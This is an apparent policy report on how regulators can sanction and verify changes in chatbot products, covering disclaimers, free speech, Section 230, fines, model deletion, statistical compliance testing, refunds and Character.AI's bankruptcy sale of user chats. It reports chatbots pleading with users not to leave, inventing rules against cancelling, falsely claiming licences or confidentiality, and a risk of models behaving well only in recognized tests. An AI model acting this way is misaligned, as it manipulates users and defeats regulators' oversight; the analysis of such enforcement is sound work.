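ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes, and Character.AI tells users to treat what its characters say as fiction. Such notices have helped a company in court at least once. Radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had repeatedly warned the journalist about its limits and the journalist soon found out that the story was false.

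That journalist was an experienced user who had reason to check, but consumer law covers a wider audience. Under the FTC's 1983 statement, accurate fine print does not necessarily correct a misleading headline, so a small notice under the chat box may not correct an advertisement that presents ChatGPT as a trustworthy source of health advice. Florida makes this point when it complains that OpenAI's advertisements don't mention errors. The DeepSeek case also shows that a warning has to appear where people will see it and in a language they read.

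A chatbot can also contradict its own disclaimer. A banner may state that every character is fictional while a character posing as a psychiatrist claims to be licensed. A survey with a control group could show whether people believe the banner or the character.

A disclaimer may help a company defend against claims about a chatbot's errors, but it is a poor defense to claims that the chatbot pressured users. A woman who has read "This is AI" knows that the messages pleading with her to stay come from a chatbot, but she may find it just as hard to leave.

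### Free speech

OpenAI will probably argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's output as speech. The best-known ruling on this comes from *Garcia*, in which Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, grew attached to a chatbot on its platform and killed himself. The company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words, much as they have a right to play a video game or read a novel.

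In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' rights, but declined to dismiss the case on that ground. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage. She found that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model were expressive. Most of the claims went ahead, including one under Florida's consumer statute.

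Conway left open whether chatbot output is speech, although her ruling is often described as deciding that it is not. She planned to return to the question later in the case, but Character Technologies, Google and several families, including Garcia's, agreed to settle in January 2026 before she decided it. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges are free to disagree.

The First Amendment might protect what chatbots say. People wrote the system prompt, chose the training examples and designed the characters, and a user who reads an interactive story has an interest in it whether a person or a machine wrote it. A law that forbids companions to express sadness when an adult leaves would regulate words because of what they convey, and American courts are suspicious of such laws.

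The strength of an agency's case depends on which statements it challenges. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so a company would have a weak defense for a false claim in an advertisement, or for a chatbot's invented rule against cancelling a subscription. It would have a stronger defense for a companion chatbot's plea at bedtime, which is less closely tied to a sale and more like fiction. The states have therefore chosen the stronger case by concentrating on OpenAI's marketing, and they will face a stronger First Amendment defense if they ask a judge to order changes in how ChatGPT talks.

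### Platform immunity

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a review site is not liable for a customer's false review. A chatbot company could argue that its model only rearranges what others wrote, either on the web pages it was trained on or in the user's messages.

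The argument's obvious weakness is that the immunity does not cover a company that is responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing the content, and a chatbot's sentences usually don't exist until the company's software produces them. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision as members of Congress, have said that it does not protect generative AI. Character Technologies did not rely on the immunity when it asked Conway to dismiss the *Garcia* case. The defense is more plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page accurately. Companies might also raise it for characters that users create, but the user supplies a description and the company's model still writes the replies.

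Companies also take a risk when they combine a Section 230 defense with a free speech defense. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Anderson v. TikTok* that the platform's recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. A chatbot company that calls the output its own speech risks the same result. It can avoid some of that conflict by relying on its users' right to listen, as Character Technologies did.

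Section 230 matters least for the claims that the states have put first, because those claims concern OpenAI's own statements about safety, not content provided by others.

### Federal attempts to override state law

A national fight over who regulates AI could also complicate several of these suits. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the FTC to explain when a state law that requires AI systems to alter truthful output conflicts with the federal ban on deception.

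An executive order cannot override a state statute. Only Congress can, or a court that finds a conflict with federal law or the Constitution. General consumer statutes are also harder to challenge than laws written for AI, because they apply to car dealers as well as OpenAI. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* states that "No law has an AI exemption." Laws on companion chatbots are easier to challenge, although the order's plan for federal legislation would leave state child safety rules in place.

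OpenAI responded to the eight states by saying it wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", which fits the case for national rules. That argument is weak against a claim that the company lied to parents in Iowa, because state courts have always heard such disputes. The states also want judges to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. The argument is stronger against this request, because a state court that granted it would be controlling research in California under a statute about honest selling.

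## Sanctions, and checking that a chatbot has changed

A government that wins a case against a chatbot company must then decide what to demand. Fines punish the company, refunds compensate its customers, and orders to change the product should stop the conduct. An official can usually confirm that a website has changed by opening the page again, but checking a chatbot once may not be enough, because one that has stopped pleading with users might start again after an update.

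### Fines and their ceilings

| Authority | What it can fine | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Breaking an FTC order, or certain rules and statutes such as ROSCA | $53,088 per violation |
| Britain's CMA | Breaking consumer law | 10% of turnover |
| National authorities in coordinated EU cases | Infringements that affect several member states | At least 4% of turnover in those states, or at least €2 million if turnover is unknown |
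| European Commission, under the November 2026 proposal | Widespread infringements with an EU dimension | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

The EU's "at least" means that every member state must allow fines of up to 4% and may allow more.

The American figure took effect in January 2025, according to the FTC. It apparently still applies, because the government made no inflation adjustment for 2026, according to another agency's notice in the Federal Register (2026). Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744* explains that the FTC can't normally get a penalty for a first deceptive advertisement, but it can once a company violates a consent order. A first settlement is therefore valuable to the FTC mainly because it exposes the company to penalties if it violates the order.

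A penalty for each violation can become absurdly large when the product talks to millions of people. If a million users say goodnight to a companion chatbot every evening and it pleads with 1% of them to stay, the maximum penalty for those 10,000 pleas, at $53,088 each, is about $531 million a night. No judge would award that, since courts consider a company's conduct and its ability to pay. The order should define a violation more sensibly, for example as a day on which the chatbot pleads too often.

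In Britain the CMA can impose fines and order refunds without going to court, according to White & Case's *Hidden fees, real consequences*. It first used these powers in April 2026, against two driving schools owned by the AA, a motoring association, over "drip pricing", in which compulsory fees appear late in the purchase. The AA settled five months after the investigation opened, paying a £4.2 million fine and agreeing to refund more than £760,000 (Wilson Sonsini's *CMA Drives On with New Consumer Protection Powers* (2026)). The fine was more than five times the refunds, so the AA would have lost money even if it had kept every late fee. Osborne Clarke's *CMA issues first fines under its new UK direct consumer enforcement powers* (2026) reports that three other businesses were fined between £473,000 and £889,200.

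Agencies also close cases in return for commitments, as Italy did with DeepSeek. Commitments bring changes sooner than a trial would, but usually without a finding that the company broke the law. They also have to be binding, because a company that changes its chatbot voluntarily can change it back.

### Deleting data and the models built on it

The FTC has ordered companies to destroy AI models, so far mostly to keep them from benefiting from training data they obtained improperly. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and, according to the FTC, misled users about its face recognition. In 2021 the FTC made it delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' biometric information. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had to delete models built on personal information from children under 13 who had used Kurbo's weight-loss app.

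Deleting only the data would have left them with that benefit. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, adds that models can retain personal information from their training, and that outsiders can sometimes extract it. So a company that erases a child's chats may not have removed them from its chatbot. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has also named deleting a model as a possible remedy.

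This remedy would suit a company that promised to keep users' chats confidential and then trained on them. It fits the bedtime plea less well, because a model may have learned to plead from ratings that the company collected lawfully. There would then be no unlawfully obtained data to remove, and an agency could instead forbid the company to offer that version until it passes a test. Deleting a large language model is also a much harsher penalty than deleting a photo app's face recognition model, because retraining costs far more. Many companies that offer companion apps could not comply anyway, since another company owns the model.

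### Have earlier sanctions worked?

The evidence is thin, and most of it comes from individual companies. In January 2022 France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because users could accept tracking cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. The companies had three months to fix this before a daily penalty of €100,000 began. The fine and the deadline clearly led Google to start adding a "Reject all" button in France that April.

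They did not keep Google from being fined again. In September 2025 the CNIL fined it €325 million, partly over how it obtained consent to advertising cookies when people created an account. This was Google's third large cookie fine from the CNIL since 2020. In the United States, a 2012 FTC order barred Facebook from misleading users about their privacy, and in 2019 the company paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

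The threat of enforcement can also work if it comes with instructions. In 2021 the Austrian privacy group noyb sent more than 500 companies draft complaints about their cookie banners and explained how to fix each violation. Within a month the companies had corrected 42% of the violations, but 82% of the companies still had at least one.

None of this evidence shows whether sanctions reduce dark patterns across a market. The 2024 sweeps found dark patterns on most of the sites checked, but nobody had run the same checklists years earlier, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Companies seem to fix the design an agency names, but they still have reasons to look for another.

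That is a bigger problem with chatbots. Suppose an order forbids a companion chatbot from saying "Please don't leave, I need you". If the company still trains it to keep people talking, the model may learn, without anyone at the company planning it, to say "before you go, I want to tell you one more thing" instead. That message held people longer in the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

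### Why "do not manipulate" is a poor order

An order to put a cancel button on an account page is easy to check. An official can click the button and see whether the subscription ends, and software can repeat the check every night. Osborne Clarke reports that the CMA already uses AI agents to follow customers' paths through websites and spot possible breaches.

An order such as "Do not manipulate users" gives the official nothing comparable to look for. It may also be unenforceable in the United States, where a court order must describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical testing company, to maintain a reasonable data security program. The court held that the order did not prohibit any specific act and that its standard was too indefinite for a judge to enforce. A company accused of manipulation could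 likewise say it had considered "I'll miss you" a friendly goodbye.

A clearly worded order can still be hard to obey. A web developer can remove a pre-ticked box completely, but a company that wants to stop its chatbot from pleading has to rewrite the system prompt, retrain the model or filter its replies. These methods can make pleas rarer but can't guarantee that there will never be another, so an order that forbids every plea would put even a diligent company in breach.

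### Terms that an agency could check

A workable order would name the forbidden replies, say how often the chatbot may slip, and give the agency several ways to find out.

| Term | What it could require of the companion chatbot | How the agency would check |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden replies, with examples | After a goodbye, no claims to be hurt, no blame, and no hints at something left unsaid; "Sleep well" is fine | Scripted farewells, scored by people |
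| Measured ceiling | Forbidden replies to no more than 1% of goodbyes, for lonely users as well as others | A test of fixed size, described below |
| Limits on training | No rewards for keeping users after they say goodbye | Training objectives and instructions to raters |
| Log retention | A random sample of farewells for six months; every system prompt and model version for five years | Comparison with the agency's own recordings |
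| Tests before release | The full test on each new version, with every attempt reported | Reruns on the preserved version |
| Independent assessor | An outside expert whom the agency can reject | The assessor's raw data |
| Access for testers | No blocking or special treatment of undercover accounts | Comparison of testers' chats with ordinary users' |

The examples in an order matter as much as its definitions. An order could include fifty replies that break the rule and fifty that don't, each with a sentence explaining why. Engineers could use these to train and test the model. The agency should keep other examples and its test scripts secret, because a company could otherwise train the chatbot to behave well only in conversations it recognizes.

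Some conduct is serious enough to deserve a simpler rule. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a coalition of attorneys general set nine conditions for any buyer of Character.AI, including effective age checks and the removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers. The coalition also wanted account-wide advertising opt-outs and limits on training with users' chats. An official can check for a character called "Licensed Psychologist" almost as easily as for a cancel button, though a character with an innocent name could still claim a license in conversation.

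Independent assessors have a mixed record. The 2012 Facebook order required regular outside assessments, and in 2017 the accounting firm PwC reported that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. By then the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of users. The 2019 order requires the assessor to do its own sampling and testing instead of relying mainly on what managers say, and lets the FTC remove the assessor. An order for a chatbot should have the same terms, since an assessor who only reads the company's safety policy will not see the chatbot plead with users.

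FTC orders commonly let the agency's staff pose as customers without warning, so undercover testing of a chatbot after a settlement would need no new legal mechanism. These orders often last 20 years, but a list of forbidden replies will become outdated much sooner. The agency and the company could revise the examples every year and keep the definitions unchanged. These terms are easier to obtain in a settlement because a company can agree to limits on its chatbot's speech that an American judge might hesitate to impose.

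### Testing a ceiling of 1%

Suppose the order allows the companion chatbot to plead in at most 1% of farewells. The agency runs 299 test conversations, using separate accounts to keep them independent, and finds no pleas. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. The agency can therefore say with 95% confidence that the chatbot complies.

Companies that have complied with the order would often fail this test. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.5%, half the ceiling, would pass only about 22% of the time (0.995²⁹⁹). At a rate of 0.1%, it would still fail about one time in four.

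A larger test that allows a few failures is fairer:

| Test | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | At 0.5% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 conversations, no failures | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1,049 conversations, up to 5 failures | 5% | 57% | Over 99% |
| 3,000 conversations, up to 20 failures | 3.5% | 92% | Over 99% |

In 299 conversations, a chatbot at the ceiling produces about three pleas on average and one at half the ceiling produces one or two, so chance can easily hide the difference. In 3,000 conversations the averages are 30 and 15, which are much easier to tell apart. A chatbot at the ceiling is therefore slightly less likely to pass the largest test, while one well below the ceiling is far more likely to pass it.

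Failing the test doesn't prove a violation. For example, 25 pleas in 3,000 conversations is a measured rate of 0.8%, which is below the 1% ceiling but too close to it to rule out a true rate of 1%. An agency should have evidence that the true rate is above 1% before it asks for a penalty, which takes at least 40 pleas in a test of this size. If there are between 21 and 39 pleas, the sensible response is to require more testing or another attempt to fix the chatbot.

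Scoring errors could invalidate the result. If the chatbot's true rate is 0.5% and scorers wrongly flag another 0.5% of harmless farewells, the chatbot will appear to be at the ceiling and will almost certainly fail. The agency should check its scorers as carefully as in the original undercover test.

The order also has to limit retakes. A chatbot with a true rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-conversation test, but the chance rises to 40% if the company can take the test ten times and report the best result. Setting separate ceilings for different groups makes it more likely that a compliant chatbot will fail. A chatbot that pleads with 0.5% of users in each of five groups would pass all five of the largest tests only about 65% of the time. The agency should therefore expect an occasional failure and retest that group with new conversations.

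The 3,000 conversations would take about 750 hours, and the company should pay for them.

A ceiling should not allow the chatbot to plead with the other 1%, since a single reply can still breach EU law. The order should say that the ceiling only decides when penalties for breaking the order begin, and that the company must still correct any plea it learns about.

#### Starting again after an update

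The agency has to restart its count with each new version of a chatbot, because a test result describes only the version tested. Suppose one version produces pleas in 0.1% of conversations, and the agency finds three in its first 2,900. The company then releases a version that produces them in 5% of conversations, and the agency finds five more in its last 100. The total of eight is well under the limit of 20, so the product passes even though the version people now use produces pleas at five times the ceiling.

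"Version" should include the system prompt, the memory feature and the filters. A company that rents the model for its app also needs to know when the supplier replaces it, so its contract should either fix a dated version of the model or require advance notice of a replacement.

If a company must wait for 3,000 test conversations before every release, it might put off improvements, including safety fixes. OpenAI reduced the sycophancy in its April 2025 update overnight by changing the system prompt, and a retesting order should not delay a fix like that. An agency could let a company release emergency fixes immediately if it runs the full test within, say, two weeks. For minor changes, the agency could accept a smaller test first, as long as the company can quickly restore the earlier version.

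### Refunds when the harm is uneven

Refunds are harder to calculate for a manipulative chatbot than for a hidden fee, which takes about the same amount from every customer. A chatbot may lead one person to pay for a year's subscription, cause another to lose sleep and do a third no harm.

The easiest case is a chatbot that talks people out of cancelling. Suppose 1,000 subscribers try to cancel, the chatbot pleads with all of them, and 400 stay for another six months at $10 a month. An experiment shows that 250 of every 1,000 would have stayed without the plea. The plea therefore kept 150 people, who paid $9,000 in total, but nobody can tell which of the 400 they were. The agency could give each of the 400 a full refund of $60, for a total of $24,000, or split the $9,000 and give each of them $22.50. The full refund seems fairer to the people who would otherwise have left, and the company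 created the uncertainty about who they are.

Amazon's settlement sent automatic payments only to customers who had hardly used Prime, since they were the least likely to have wanted it. That rule would work badly for a companion chatbot because it would exclude heavy users, and heavy use may be the injury. Dates are a better guide to who should be paid, since the logs can show which users said they wanted to cancel and when, what the chatbot replied, and when they finally left.

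Finding those people requires searching intimate conversations, and a letter about a refund from a romantic chatbot could cause trouble at home. The company should contact users inside the app and let them choose how to receive the money.

In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use its usual route to federal court to recover money for consumers. The agency can still seek refunds under ROSCA, which would cover many cancellation cases. In cases that rest only on deception or unfairness, it must first win in its own administrative process and then show a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. States have their own refund powers, and since 2022 EU law has given consumers a right to remedies such as compensation or a price reduction.

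Users of a free chatbot have given the company their time and personal information but no money, so there is no payment to refund. Dividing a fund equally would achieve little, since $20 million shared among ten million users is $2 each. An agency could instead make the company tell users what the chatbot did, let them download their conversations, and delete the chatbot's memory of them if they ask. Someone who lost a job or became seriously ill because of the chatbot needs to be able to bring her own claim, and a refund program should not require her to give that up.

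### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Sanctions work best on a company that expects to stay in business. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International (2026). A fine of 10% of turnover would hardly matter to a company in that position. If its annual turnover were $30 million, the fine would be $3 million, or about eleven days of losses.

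Bankruptcy doesn't end a government's consumer case. A court can still order the company to stop the conduct and can set a penalty, but the government generally can't collect the penalty directly and has to file a claim like other creditors. Any money it gets may leave less for those creditors, possibly including injured users.

#### The states' conditions

Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia gave the court their notice with the nine conditions. Character.AI had already restricted what minors could do on the platform, but the restrictions were voluntary and incomplete, and a buyer could reverse them, as the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) points out. Several states had been investigating the company since 2024. If they had obtained a binding order that also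 covered any successor, they would have entered the bankruptcy in a much stronger position.

Their notice was not binding. On 5 November the company filed a standard contract for buyers that included none of the nine conditions, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The judge, Brendan Shannon, had already indicated that he would overrule objections to the bidding rules.

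The opening bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day before Character.AI selected it (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. Its November contract depended on a court order that would transfer users' chats without their further consent and free the buyer from liability for "any user interactions" before the sale. According to Rijo (2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*), Character.AI's promises in the contract about privacy and age checks would expire when the sale closed. On those terms, the states could pursue what remained of the old company for its past conduct, but the chatbot would continue under a new owner that was not liable for that conduct.

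#### The chat logs

The buyer wanted the conversations, among other things. Hong reports that the sale covered the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with IP addresses and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. Under the terms proposed in November, a buyer would not have had to honor requests to delete data (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*).

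Users had reason to think their chats would stay private. When somebody asked, the chatbot called itself "a safe, confidential space" and promised to share nothing without permission. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office quoted this reply in a court filing and called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous", as Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. The reply is also a good candidate for a deception charge, since it makes a factual promise that could easily affect what people tell the chatbot. But winning that case against a bankrupt company would not keep the chats private.

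At the states' urging, the bankruptcy court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on what a sale would mean for users (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*). Then 42 attorneys general asked the judge to reject the proposed terms and at least exclude children's conversations from the sale. They also wanted him to exclude models trained on sensitive chats, citing the Everalbum and WW orders. Character.AI had told the bidder that it recorded where each model's training data came from, according to Jones, so separating the models might be possible.

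The objections seem to have had some effect. Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won a separate license to some of the technology for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promised not to transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to Smirks and Pangs. Adults' chat histories would move with the platform so that adults could keep using it. Shannon is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December 2026.

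Keeping the promise about minors depends on knowing which users are minors. The states had warned that Character.AI might have recorded many children's data as adult data, since a 13-year-old can claim to be 20. Any children's chats recorded this way would go to the new owner along with the adults' chats.

Deleting all the children's conversations would protect their privacy but could destroy evidence. Kentucky is still suing Character.AI, and the state's lawyers may need to know what the chatbot told children and how often. The court could order a neutral custodian to keep a sealed copy of the relevant logs, let only the parties see it under a judge's supervision, and destroy it when the cases end.
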